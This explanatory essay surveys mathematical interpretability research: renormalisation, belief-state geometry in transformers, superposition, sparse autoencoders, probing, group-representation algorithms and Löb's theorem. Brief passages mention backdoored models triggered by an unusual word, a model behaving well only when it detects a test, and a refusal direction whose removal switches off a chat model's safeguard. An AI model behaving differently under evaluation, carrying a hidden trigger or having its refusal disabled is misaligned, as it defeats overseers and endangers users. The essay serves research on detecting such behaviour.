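Physicists connect small-scale and large-scale descriptions through renormalisation. They average over the finest details, then adjust the rules of the coarser description so that it still predicts the right large-scale measurements. Consider a long row of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down, where K is the strength with which neighbours tend to align. Averaging over every second magnet leaves a sparser row of the same kind with a new strength K′, where

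tanh K′ = (tanh K)².

If K starts at 1, three rounds reduce it to 0.66, 0.35 and 0.11. From far enough away, the magnets look independent. Physicists call a detail irrelevant if it fades this way and relevant if it grows.

Interpretability has no comparable rule for what to ignore. A small sparse autoencoder may find a single feature for "scientist", while a larger one splits it into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) want the trained network to determine the right level of detail, and they want limits on how much the ignored details can affect its behaviour.

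In magnets, the obvious scale is distance. In image generators that work by removing noise, the noise level plays a similar role, because noise hides fine texture before it hides the overall composition. Language models have several possible scales, including passage length and the strength of correlations in their internal activity, and nobody knows which to use or how to combine them. Greenspan and colleagues do not claim that networks meet the physicists' strict definition, and they note that little work has been done on renormalisation as an interpretability tool.

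A call for research projects, *opportunity space renormalization for ai safety*, treats sparse autoencoders as a first approximation to build on. One aim is to find out whether deception separates from finer details at some scale. These are plans, so there are no results yet to place on the four-level scale.

Worst-case guarantees may be the hardest part. Small details have small effects at a distance in the row of magnets, but in a language model, one unusual word could set off harmful behaviour that someone had trained into it. Averaging over fine details could hide the connection between the word and the behaviour.

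### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of deep learning, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. Their evidence includes solvable models, infinite-size limits, muP, patterns that recur across different networks, and simple empirical laws.

One such law concerns the curvature of the loss. If the loss is (h/2)w², where h is the curvature, a gradient step of size η multiplies w by 1 − ηh, so training becomes unstable when h is above 2/η. For a step size of 0.01, the limit is 200. In experiments that use the whole dataset at every step, the largest curvature rises to about this limit and then stays near it. Theorists can explain why it stops there, but not why it rises in realistic networks. Similarly, they know that loss falls as a power of the amount of data, compute and model size, but nobody can reliably calculate the exponents of these scaling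 laws in advance.

One objection is that decades of work have produced no theory. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's success is recent and that researchers can now measure every weight and slope. They accept that explaining a whole language model will take a long time, but note that muP was useful without such an explanation. Another objection is that AI will work out the theory before people do. They think AI is unlikely to do this alone, which is a risky forecast now that AI systems prove research-level theorems. Their stronger reply is that people who oversee AI will need a theory they can follow.

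They also argue that a theory could help with safety. It could give regulators the clear terms they need to describe AI systems. Researchers could also use it to test the assumptions behind interpretability, such as the idea that features are directions in a network's activity, and to explain how internal mechanisms form during training.

Both benefits are indirect. Learning mechanics aims to predict average behaviour accurately rather than give worst-case guarantees, and it mostly describes totals and averages over many weights and examples. Two networks could match on all of these and still pursue different goals. Simon and colleagues place a model's goals and personality at the level of psychology, the furthest from their own. None of their ten open problems is about what goal a network will learn. The closest is whether training minimises some measure of a function's complexity and, if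 so, which one.

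## Computational mechanics: how a predictor represents its beliefs

Computational mechanics addresses a question that learning mechanics leaves open, which is what a network represents at a particular point in a text. Physicists developed it to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, and it starts from the process that generates the data instead of the network. If that process has hidden states that affect what it will produce next, the best possible predictor must track how probable each state is, given everything observed so far. The predictor's "belief state" is just this list of probabilities.

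### A process with three states

A hidden Markov model moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities and emits a token at each move. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple one that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. It has three states, one for each step in the cycle. An observer who starts watching at an unknown moment gives each state a probability of 1/3.

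Suppose the first token is 1. It cannot be the fixed 0, so it is either the fixed 1 or a random bit. The fixed 1 was certain to produce this token, while a random bit had a probability of one half of doing so, so the odds are 2 to 1 in favor of the fixed 1. The process has since moved on by one state, so the next token is a random bit with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the next token is another 1, it must have been the random bit. The observer then knows that the fixed 0 comes next, and knows the state of the process at every later step.

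| Tokens seen | About to emit 0 | About to emit 1 | About to emit a random bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 00 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Longer sequences lead only to beliefs already in the table. The process needs three states to generate its output, but the predictor needs seven belief states.

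Three of the seven beliefs make 0 and 1 equally likely as the next token: the belief before any data, the one after 10 and the one after 01. They differ in their predictions for the token after that, which is certain to be 0 after 01 but has only a one-in-four chance of being 0 after 10. A predictor that merged these three beliefs would predict the next token just as well, but the one after it less well. Training on next-token prediction can therefore teach a network about the more distant future.

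For any hidden Markov model, let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the table of probabilities that the process, starting in state i, emits token x and moves to state j. If the current belief is the row of probabilities η, the belief after seeing x is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (the sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾).

### Beliefs that form a fractal

Three probabilities that add up to one can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where the corners represent certainty. With more states, the point lies in a simplex, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a triangle. The belief-state geometry is the arrangement of all the beliefs a predictor can reach, which for the process above is seven points.

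A process called Mess3, which has three states and three letters (A, B and C), has a much richer geometry. In the version that Shai and colleagues used, the process stays in its current state 90% of the time and otherwise moves to one of the other two, then emits the letter of the state it is in 85% of the time. Any state can emit any letter, so the observer is never certain of the state. After one A, the probability of A's state is 0.85, and after a second A it is 0.97. If a B follows the first A instead, the probability is 0.59 for B's state and 0.36 for A's.

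Each letter maps the triangle to a smaller, distorted copy inside it. Each further letter makes copies inside those copies, and repeating this without end gives the set of beliefs a fractal shape. Nothing in a string such as ABABCAB suggests this shape, so finding it inside a network would be good evidence for the theory.

### Looking for the fractal in a transformer

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3 strings, with four layers, one attention head per layer and inputs of ten letters. At each position, the network had a list of 64 numbers, the residual stream, which each layer used and added to. They calculated the correct belief b for every possible input and recorded the network's activity a. They then used linear regression to find the W and c that made Wa + c as close as possible to b.

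The fractal appeared in a two-dimensional projection of the 64 numbers. The mean squared error was 0.0004, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.02. Three checks made an accident unlikely:

- the shape emerged gradually during training, and the fit improved as the loss fell;
- a map fitted on 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the rest;
- when the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input, the best map sent every point to the centre of the triangle.

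Mess3 is a weak test in one respect, because its belief states and next-letter probabilities carry the same information, so the network might represent only the probabilities. The researchers therefore trained another network on a process that emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same predictions for the next bit. Distances between points in the network's representation matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched distances between next-bit predictions with an R² of only 0.31.

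The linear map could recover this second geometry only from the activity of all the layers together. This result fits the theory, because the final layer has to represent only the next prediction, but combining the layers also gave the map more inputs to fit with.

The underlying theorem (level 1) covers recurrent networks, which carry a single state forward from token to token. It requires that state to hold all the information from the past that helps predict the future, but the form need not be linear. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that predicts the three-bit process perfectly even though the beliefs in it are not linearly readable. Experiments have found that ordinary training produces a linear form (level 2).

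Adam Shai and Paul Riechers co-founded Simplex, a research organisation that treats interpretability as a branch of the physics of information (Filan, 2024, *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*). Simplex, which has funding from the Astera Institute, has produced much of the later work. Other researchers have begun to build on it. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) extends the Mess3 experiment to study the effects of scale.

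### How attention builds a belief

Bayes' rule calculates each new belief from the last, whereas an attention head adds up contributions from earlier positions in parallel. In a network's first layer, each contribution depends only on the token at that position. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out the best estimate of the belief that such a sum can give. This estimate starts from the belief before any data and adds a separate correction for each token, as if that token were the only one seen.

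In Mess3, let x be the probability of moving to each of the other states. Each step back in the text multiplies a token's correction by 1 − 3x. For x = 0.15, the factor is 0.55, so a token three places back counts for about a sixth as much as the current one. In trained one-layer transformers, attention weights fell at this rate. Adding the corrections gives only approximate probabilities. If each state emits its own letter 60% of the time, three A's in a row should give A's state a probability of 0.79, but the sum gives 0.83. After the attention step, the network's activity formed the slightly wrong fractal that the sum gives, and the next part of the layer corrected it.

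The theory also predicted that one attention head would not be enough when x is above 1/3. The factor is then negative, so a token alternates between counting for and against a state as the token gets further back in the sequence. One head cannot reproduce this because attention weights cannot be negative. Networks with one head did predict worse on such data, and those with two heads learned the solution the theory gives, in which the heads push in opposite directions.

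This is a more demanding test than finding a fractal, because Piotrowski and colleagues derived the network's mechanism from the data and the architecture and then found it in the weights. The match was close when each state emitted its own letter between 20% and 60% of the time, and gradually worsened outside that range. They could not fully describe the step that corrects the sum, and they studied only one very regular family of processes.

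### Several sources and several factors

Text comes from many sources, such as forum posts, manuals and computer code. A good predictor has to infer which source is producing the text and what state that source is in. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is why language models get better at a task when the prompt contains more examples of it.

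In a progress report, Simplex (2025) illustrated the idea with 29 coins whose chances of heads run from 1/30 to 29/30. If the coin in use is fair, the average loss on the first flip is exactly one bit. When that flip is heads, the predictor's belief shifts towards coins that favour heads, and the expected loss on the second flip rises to 1.07 bits. With more flips, the expected loss falls back towards one bit. Networks in Simplex's experiments showed the same temporary rise, so a network's performance on a fair coin depends on which other coins were in its training data.

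In *The geometry of nonergodic composition*, Ray, Riechers and Shai trained transformers on strings that were each generated by one of two versions of Mess3. A linear map recovered the full belief over six states with an R² of about 0.985 on new strings. The same procedure gave about 0.45 on an untrained network, so a moderate score can come from the input alone.

Tracking every combination of hidden states soon becomes impossible. Twenty independent yes-or-no questions have over a million combinations of answers, far more than the width of any residual stream. A network could instead keep a separate belief about each question, which takes only 20 numbers. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested which method transformers use. They ran five small processes in parallel and gave the network one symbol for each of the 432 combinations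 of outputs. In this setup, a joint belief varies in 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs vary in 10 in total.

After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activity, whereas a joint belief would have needed 135. The five beliefs lay in nearly perpendicular planes. The main network had a width of 120, which was too narrow for the full joint belief, but networks of width 480 gave similar results.

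The researchers then replaced some symbols with random ones. An observer who cannot tell which symbols are genuine makes worse predictions by keeping the five beliefs separate. The networks still settled into about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With 20% noise they stayed close to ten, and with more noise they later used more dimensions. A network may therefore represent simplified beliefs that ignore real connections between things, at least early in training.

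A predictor's beliefs can also form shapes other than a simplex. Describing some processes would take infinitely many hidden states, but a predictor can track them with a few numbers that obey the mathematics of a quantum bit. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) found in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* that neural networks learn this compact representation on ordinary hardware. A search for simplexes in a language model could therefore miss some of its beliefs.

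### Language models and real text

All these experiments require knowing the hidden process so that the researchers have the correct belief for comparison, but nobody knows the process behind natural text.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) grouped related features in Gemma-2-9B, a nine-billion-parameter language model from Google, and found 13 groups whose combined activity roughly filled a simplex. Features that respond to different contexts can produce such a shape by chance. But if the shape encodes a belief, the position inside it should predict the next token better than any single feature does. Five of the 13 groups passed at least one of two versions of this test, and none of three random groups did.

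Levinson also pushed the model's activity towards particular corners and had another model judge whether the text changed to match. The highest-scoring group, at 0.42, was also one of the five and seemed to track whether a text was in the first or third person, but a random group scored 0.36. This is early evidence at level 3 that some simplexes matter for prediction, and weaker evidence that they are beliefs.

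In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) instead created a hidden variable whose values were known. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea nudged its activity along one of eight unrelated features. The features were assigned positions on a ring, and the active one changed about every 20 tokens, always to a neighbour. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter model on the text alone. An ideal observer who knew the full set-up could identify the active feature 76% of the time, and a linear map from the new model's activity identified it 58% of the time.

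The map matched the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49. A control model, trained on text in which the active feature could jump to any of the other seven, reached 0.41. Most of the fit therefore came from recognising the features, and only about 0.08 from knowing how they follow one another. A second test gave better evidence that the model had learned the ring. Jerpelea averaged the model's activity for each feature and compared all 2,520 ways of arranging the eight averages in a circle. The true order fitted best in this model but did not stand out in the control models.

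### Reading what a model takes its situation to be

A developer would like to know whether a model treats a conversation as a test or as ordinary use, since a model that can tell the difference might behave well only when someone is checking. Simplex suggests treating the personas a model can adopt as sources, with the prompt shifting the probabilities between them. Tests and ordinary use could be treated as sources in the same way.

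Bayes' rule would then determine how much a genuine belief should change. If a message is ten times as likely in a test as in ordinary use, it should raise the probability of a test from 10% to about 53%. A reading that jumped to 99% whenever the word "test" appeared would be measuring something else. An ordinary probe, which finds a direction in the network's activity that separates two kinds of example, has no such check. However, using this check requires knowing how likely each message is in each situation, which is practical for planted variables but not yet for natural ones.

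Researchers may also be able to read a belief from a network that doesn't use it. They could read the coin agent's estimates of future reward, but its moves did not follow them. Shai and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that they had found beliefs in their networks but had not shown that the networks calculate with them. Researchers have to change the representation and observe the network's behaviour to show that it does.

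Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama 3.2 1B, a small public language model, long lists of random numbers from a bell curve. As the bell curve's average changed, the model's activity moved along a curved path. Pushing the activity along this path changed the average of the numbers the model predicted but barely changed their spread, whereas pushing it in a straight line between two points changed both. *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them* reports reproducing these results, except for one measurement that did not match even with the original code. It proposes looking for a similar path for a model's estimate of whether someone is testing it, which would be a much vaguer quantity than the average of a list of numbers.

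Computational mechanics describes the best predictor of the training data. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) notes that the theory does not predict how a network will generalise to sequences held out of training. Simplex likewise expects behaviour on unfamiliar inputs to depend on the architecture as well as the data. Chat models are also no longer pure predictors once developers have trained them with rewards. In the coin game, predicting the training levels never required separate beliefs about the coin and the end of the level, so the theory does not predict which of the two a network would track after someone moved the coin.

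## Linear algebra and representation theory: how networks store concepts

Researchers found belief states by applying linear maps to a network's activity. Most interpretability research similarly assumes that a network stores each concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of its activity. This is called the linear representation hypothesis. A layer with n neurons produces n numbers for each input, which define a point in n-dimensional space. If one direction in that space stands for "the text is in French", the point lies further along it when the text is French.

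In n dimensions, at most n directions can be perpendicular to one another. Levine points out that a language model has only thousands of dimensions per layer but seems to represent millions of concepts.

### Five features in a plane

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed that networks fit in the extra features by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which is called superposition. This causes small errors when a network reads a feature, but the errors stay tolerable if only a few features are active at once.

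A pentagon shows how it works. Draw five arrows from the centre of a regular pentagon to its corners, one for each feature, so that neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart. The network's activity is the sum of the arrows for the active features, and projecting the activity onto an arrow reads that feature. If features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, feature 1 reads

1 + cos 72° = 1.31

instead of 1. The extra 0.31 is interference from feature 2. The three inactive features all have negative readings, which the network's nonlinear function can replace with zero, so the result is roughly right.

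Other pairs cause more interference. Features 1 and 3 are 144 degrees apart, and when both are active, the readout for each is only 0.19, while the readout for feature 2, which is inactive, is 0.62. Five features can share a plane only if such pairs are rarely active together.

*Toy Models of Superposition* tested the idea on small networks that compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. After training, the directions representing the features formed opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Superposition appeared abruptly as the features became sparser. This is level 2 evidence, and the researchers thought it very unclear which results would carry over to real networks.

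For any fixed limit on overlap, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/64, compared with 0.31 for neighbours in the pentagon.

### Compressed sensing and its missing assumption

Storing features is useful only if something can read them back. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, studies how to recover them. Let x be a list of m feature strengths, at most s of them nonzero. The network stores y = Φx, where the columns of the matrix Φ are the feature directions. When there are fewer dimensions than features, infinitely many lists give the same y. Of these, compressed sensing picks the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values.

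Emmanuel Candès proved that this recovers x exactly under a condition on Φ, and Cai and Zhang later found the best constant. The condition is that Φ changes the squared length of any list with at most 2s nonzero entries by a proportion of no more than δ, where δ is less than 1/√2. A random Φ very probably meets it once n is larger than a constant times

s log(m/s).

With 10 active features out of a million, s log(m/s) is about 115. With 10 out of two million it is about 122, so doubling the number of features hardly increases the width the network needs.

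This theorem assumes a more powerful way of recovering features than a real network has. Finding the smallest sum takes a search, whereas the next layer can only multiply by a matrix and apply a simple nonlinear function. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proved that a purely linear readout needs a width that grows almost as the square of the number of active features, so doubling that number roughly quadruples the width instead of doubling it. The width still grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features, which is compatible with the superposition hypothesis.

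A network needs more width to compute new features than to store them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem by Adler and Shavit about features of the form "A and B". Storing a million of these features takes a width of about log(1,000,000), or 14, ignoring constants. A network design that can compute any chosen list of a million, with a fixed number of layers and limited precision, needs a width of about 3,700. A network specialised for one list may need less.

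Interpretability researchers cannot assume that Φ is known. They can record a trained network's activity y on many inputs, but they must infer both the feature directions and the feature strengths from it. This problem is called dictionary learning. Classical theorems guarantee a unique answer, apart from the order and scale of the directions, if the strengths are exactly sparse and the features occur in well-spread combinations. Language may not meet the second condition, because some of its features occur together. For example, every text about dogs is also about animals.

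### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to learn the dictionary by training. It turns the activity y into a long list of strengths z, rebuilds y as a combination Dz of learned directions of length 1, and minimises

½‖y − Dz‖² + λ × (the sum of the entries of z),

where no entry of z is negative. The penalty λ encourages it to use few directions at a time.

That penalty can produce the wrong dictionary. Suppose "animal" and "dog" are perpendicular directions, and a text about dogs activates both with strength 1. With the true dictionary, the penalty for this text is 2λ. With a dictionary that has a single merged direction halfway between them, the penalty is √2λ, or about 1.41λ, and the reconstruction is equally good. The autoencoder may then learn one direction for dogs and another for "animals except dogs". A researcher who watched only the second direction would conclude that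 a text about dogs was not about animals.

Levine's open problem MAIS-03 (Math for AI Safety) is to determine when the best possible dictionary contains the true directions and when it merges features that occur together. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) cites a proof that sparse autoencoders recover extremely sparse features if all directions are at least 90 degrees apart. That condition is severe, because at most 2n directions in n dimensions can satisfy it.

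Training may not find the best dictionary anyway. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, generated data from 256 known features in 64 dimensions, with about eight active at a time in the basic setting. Some features could occur only together with a "parent" feature, as dogs do with animals. Across 200 autoencoders in ten settings:

- none recovered the full set of features, and none merged two features in the predicted way;
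- reconstruction was nearly perfect;
- the learned lists had 10 to 28 times the true density of active entries.

For a typical feature, the best-matching direction had a cosine of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true one, below the 0.95 Plascencia required to count the feature as recovered. Another 3,300 runs with a more common training method also produced no recoveries or merges. The experiment used the most basic kind of autoencoder, and newer designs might do better. It still shows that good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

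Nobody has a list of the true features in a language model, so researchers judge the learned directions by whether people can interpret them. Many are very easy to interpret. Garg and colleagues note that researchers now use such features to explain how language models write poems and answer simple questions. To improve search across languages, others have removed the features that mark a text's language.

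In 2025, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) compared poorly with simpler tools in *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks*, by Lewis Smith, Neel Nanda and colleagues, and in another paper subtitled *Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders*. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues reviewed 138 studies and found that results often depended on what the autoencoders were compared with. In one case, classifiers built on autoencoder features lost much of their apparent advantage once researchers gave ordinary classifiers a better way to combine information from across a text.

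One benchmark tests how well researchers can make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public chat model, answer in a chosen language. A simple method subtracts the model's average activity on one set of examples from its average on another, then adds the difference to the model's activity. It scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for the same calculation with autoencoder features. The two methods used different layers, so Lamsiyah and colleagues do not attribute the whole gap to the autoencoder.

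Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions had hardly moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard measures. A high interpretability score therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the variables the network uses.

As of late 2026, sparse autoencoders are useful for exploring a model when nobody knows which concepts to look for. If the concept is known, a simpler method is often as good or better. Sparse autoencoders work on large models (level 3), but the mathematics does not yet guarantee what they find. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that researchers have little understanding of whether the learned dictionaries meet the conditions for a unique answer, and argues that the usual, nearly linear encoder is too simple to solve the sparse recovery problem that the theorems describe.

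Developers could instead train networks whose features are easier to recover. MAIS-04 asks how much performance a small network must give up to keep every overlap between its feature directions below a given limit. Penalising the average squared overlap is a natural method, but it might not reduce the largest overlap. For example, the penalty is lower for overlaps of 0, 0 and 0.5 than for 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, although the first set has the larger maximum. Nobody has settled whether this happens in the trained networks MAIS-04 describes.

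### Probing and steering

A probe reads a known concept from a network's activity, and steering changes the activity to alter what the network does. Levine illustrates both with the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table ...". Let h be the activity at the last word. A probe for grammatical number is a list of weights ℓ for which ℓ·h exceeds a threshold when the subject is plural. Adding a steering vector v to h makes "are" more likely relative to "is".

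The probe and the steering vector for a concept can point in different directions. Suppose a network with two dimensions stores "plural" along (1, 0) and "past tense" along (1, 1). The probe (1, −1) reads "plural" perfectly, because it gives 1 for (1, 0) and 0 for (1, 1). The probe (0, 1) reads "past tense" equally well. But steering by adding the plural probe would lower the past-tense reading by 1 and push the verb towards the present. Garg and colleagues explain that a feature's storage direction must be nearly perpendicular to the other features' probes, not to their storage directions.

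Park, Choe and Veitch looked for a different way to measure angles that would connect the two. They wanted an inner product under which concepts that can vary independently, such as number and tense, are perpendicular. In the example above, such a product is

⟨x, y⟩ = x₁y₁ − x₁y₂ − x₂y₁ + 2x₂y₂.

This inner product gives zero for (1, 0) and (1, 1). Its value for (1, 0) and any activity y is y₁ − y₂, which is what the plural probe calculates. Similarly, taking the inner product with the steering vector (1, 1) gives the past-tense probe. With the right inner product, each steering vector therefore determines the probe for the same concept.

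Ordinary angles cannot do this because a network's coordinates are partly arbitrary. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final activity by a vector for that token. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how changing the coordinates of the activity, and changing the token vectors to match, leaves every prediction the same. For example, doubling one coordinate of the activity and halving it in the token vectors changes the angles between concepts but not the model's output. Park, Choe and Veitch estimate their inner product from the token vectors.

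*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which changes of coordinates are treated as irrelevant. A claim that two concepts are perpendicular has no clear meaning until someone specifies which changes are irrelevant.

Probing and steering work on real language models, at level 3. Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction controls refusal in several public chat models. It predicts whether a model will refuse a request, and adding or subtracting it turns refusal on or off. Anyone with access to the weights could therefore switch off this safeguard. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a similar "truth direction" that separates true from false statements on many topics. Researchers have to build a probe for this direction from statements whose truth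 they already know, so it may be detecting what people believe rather than what is true.

A concept, like a belief state, can be readable in a network that doesn't use it. Shi and colleagues describe a proof that suitable random layers already contain readable answers to every question of the form "are A and B both active?". To test whether a network uses a direction, researchers use activation patching, in which they replace the activity along that direction with its value from another input and see whether the output changes.

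Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a counterexample by Makelov and others in which even this test misleads. For instance, suppose a network stores a concept as +1 or −1 in its first coordinate, but its output depends only on the second, which is normally always zero. A researcher tests the diagonal direction by copying the component along it from (1, 0) into (−1, 0), which gives (0, 1). The output changes because the edit made the second coordinate nonzero, so the test wrongly suggests that the network relies on the concept.

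### Networks that learn to multiply in a group

Arithmetic gives researchers a known correct answer to compare with a network's mechanism. Networks that learn to add on a clock with p hours provide the clearest success of this kind. Nanda and colleagues took apart a small transformer trained on a 113-hour clock and worked out the steps of the wave-based method that it learned through grokking, a Fourier algorithm:

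1. Turn each input a into the angle 2πka/p, for some whole number k called the frequency, and store its sine and cosine.
2. Combine the values for a and b with the usual trigonometric identities to get the sine and cosine of the summed angle.
3. Score each possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is largest when c is the correct sum.

Combining several frequencies separates the correct answer more clearly from the others. On a 12-hour clock with frequency k = 1, the correct answer scores 1, and the answers one hour away score 0.87. If the network adds the scores for k = 5, the correct answer's total is 2, and no other answer's total is more than 1.

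*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended this to other groups. A group is a set with a multiplication that can be undone, such as the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where multiplying means doing one rearrangement after another. The order usually matters, so angles alone are no longer enough. A representation ρ replaces each element with a matrix so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). It is irreducible if no smaller set of directions forms a representation of its own. For a clock, the matrices are rotations, and each frequency gives a different irreducible representation.

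The general algorithm uses a representation ρ to turn a and b into matrices, multiplies them, and scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(abc⁻¹). The trace is largest when this matrix is the identity, as it is when c = ab. Chughtai and colleagues proved that the algorithm always gives the correct answer the highest score, although some representations give other answers the same score.

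The claim that networks learn this algorithm is based on observation, at level 2. In a network trained on the 120 rearrangements, the traces from two irreducible representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. One representation records only whether a rearrangement is even or odd, and the other uses 4 × 4 matrices. Replacing the network's scores with a combination of these two traces reduced the loss on new examples by 70%, so most of the remaining variance was noise.

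Networks trained from different random initial weights learned different representations, and in a different order. Someone who understood one network would know what kind of algorithm to expect in the next, but not which version. The problem in MAIS-05 is to find the probability that training produces each set of representations, given the network's width and the strength of the penalty on large weights.

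*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves part of an answer. It studies two-layer networks that square the input to each neuron and are trained on the whole multiplication table in very small steps. From a random start, each neuron almost surely ends with a single irreducible representation. If the order of multiplication does not matter, as in clock arithmetic, each nontrivial representation is equally likely. On a 113-hour clock, a network with 500 neurons would therefore have more than a 99% chance of using all 56 frequencies. Trained networks often use only some of the available representations, so the theorem leaves out something that matters in practice. A likely candidate is the penalty on large weights, which MAIS-05 includes.

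The choice of nonlinear function also matters. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, studied a single neuron that replaces negative numbers with zero, and found that training has a positive probability of switching it off permanently while its weights are still spread across many frequencies. Training therefore need not give every neuron a single frequency. The result does not rule out Fourier structure in whole networks, because one neuron cannot learn clock addition by itself.

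A theorem by Marchetti and colleagues derives representations from symmetry instead of training. It assumes that shifting a network's input by any group element leaves its output unchanged, and that the output determines the weights up to a change of basis. Each neuron's weights must then form an irreducible representation, up to a fixed linear map. Networks that multiply group elements do not meet the first assumption, because their output has to change with the input.

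Networks with Fourier structure can also use different algorithms. Zhong and colleagues found two for clock addition, which they named the clock and the pizza. The clock adds the two angles, while the pizza averages two points on a circle, so its confidence depends on how far apart the inputs are. They measured this dependence with a score, where higher means less dependence, and found 0.85 for a clock network and 0.17 for a pizza network. The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), trained with several learning rules, all scored between 0.976 and 0.990, consistent with the clock.

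### Does the simplest solution have to be readable?

The learning coefficient from singular learning theory may offer another way to predict the mechanism. If the exact fits with the smallest coefficient were always Fourier solutions, the theory would explain both why a Bayesian learner favours the algorithm and why it is readable.

MAIS-06 states this as a precise question. The network has H neurons, with H at least 2p − 1, and computes

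f(a, b) = Σⱼ Vⱼ (uⱼ(a) + vⱼ(b))².

Each neuron looks up one number for a and one for b, adds them, squares the sum and multiplies the result by an output vector Vⱼ. Some exact fits are Fourier solutions, in which each contributing neuron uses a single frequency. The problem is to prove or refute that, within a bounded region around a Fourier solution, every exact fit with the smallest local learning coefficient is also a Fourier solution.

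In the smallest interesting case, p is 5 and the network has nine neurons and 135 parameters. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm for calculating the coefficient exactly, but only for polynomials in two variables, so solving the problem for this network will require exploiting the symmetry of the clock. The training data contain all 25 sums, so there are no unseen inputs on which two solutions could disagree. A proof would connect simplicity to readability in one small network. A counterexample would give researchers a solution that the Bayesian posterior favours at least as much as the Fourier one, but they might not be able to read it.

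## Mathematical logic: programs that reason about programs

An older line of alignment research began with exactly defined programs rather than trained networks, and asked what those programs could prove about one another. Much of this work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains that AI systems may one day improve themselves far beyond human intelligence, so an early system must reason reliably about its later versions.

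### Trusting a successor

Suppose an agent acts only after proving that the action is safe, and it wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't check all the successor's actions in advance, because an agent that could work them out would have little need for a successor. It needs a general argument that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the tiling problem in 2013, because the design should repeat from one version to the next like tiles on a floor. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a harder version, in which the successor is also more intelligent than the agent that builds it.

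Löb's theorem, from 1955, blocks the obvious argument. It applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers. Logicians can code every proof as a number, so PA can express claims about its own proofs. If □φ stands for "φ has a proof in PA", the theorem is:

if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

PA proves "if φ has a proof in PA, then φ" only for sentences φ that it can prove anyway. When φ is 0 = 1, the implication is equivalent to the consistency of PA, so PA can prove its own consistency only if it can also prove 0 = 1. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

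The proof relies on a sentence ψ that refers to itself and is equivalent to "if ψ has a proof, then φ". Assume that PA proves □φ → φ. PA can then carry out these steps:

1. If ψ has a proof, then so does "if ψ has a proof, then φ". PA can also prove that ψ has a proof, by checking it. Together these give a proof of φ.
2. By the assumption, φ then holds. So if ψ has a proof, then φ.
3. The last sentence is ψ itself, so PA has now proved ψ.
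4. Since ψ has a proof, step 2 gives φ.

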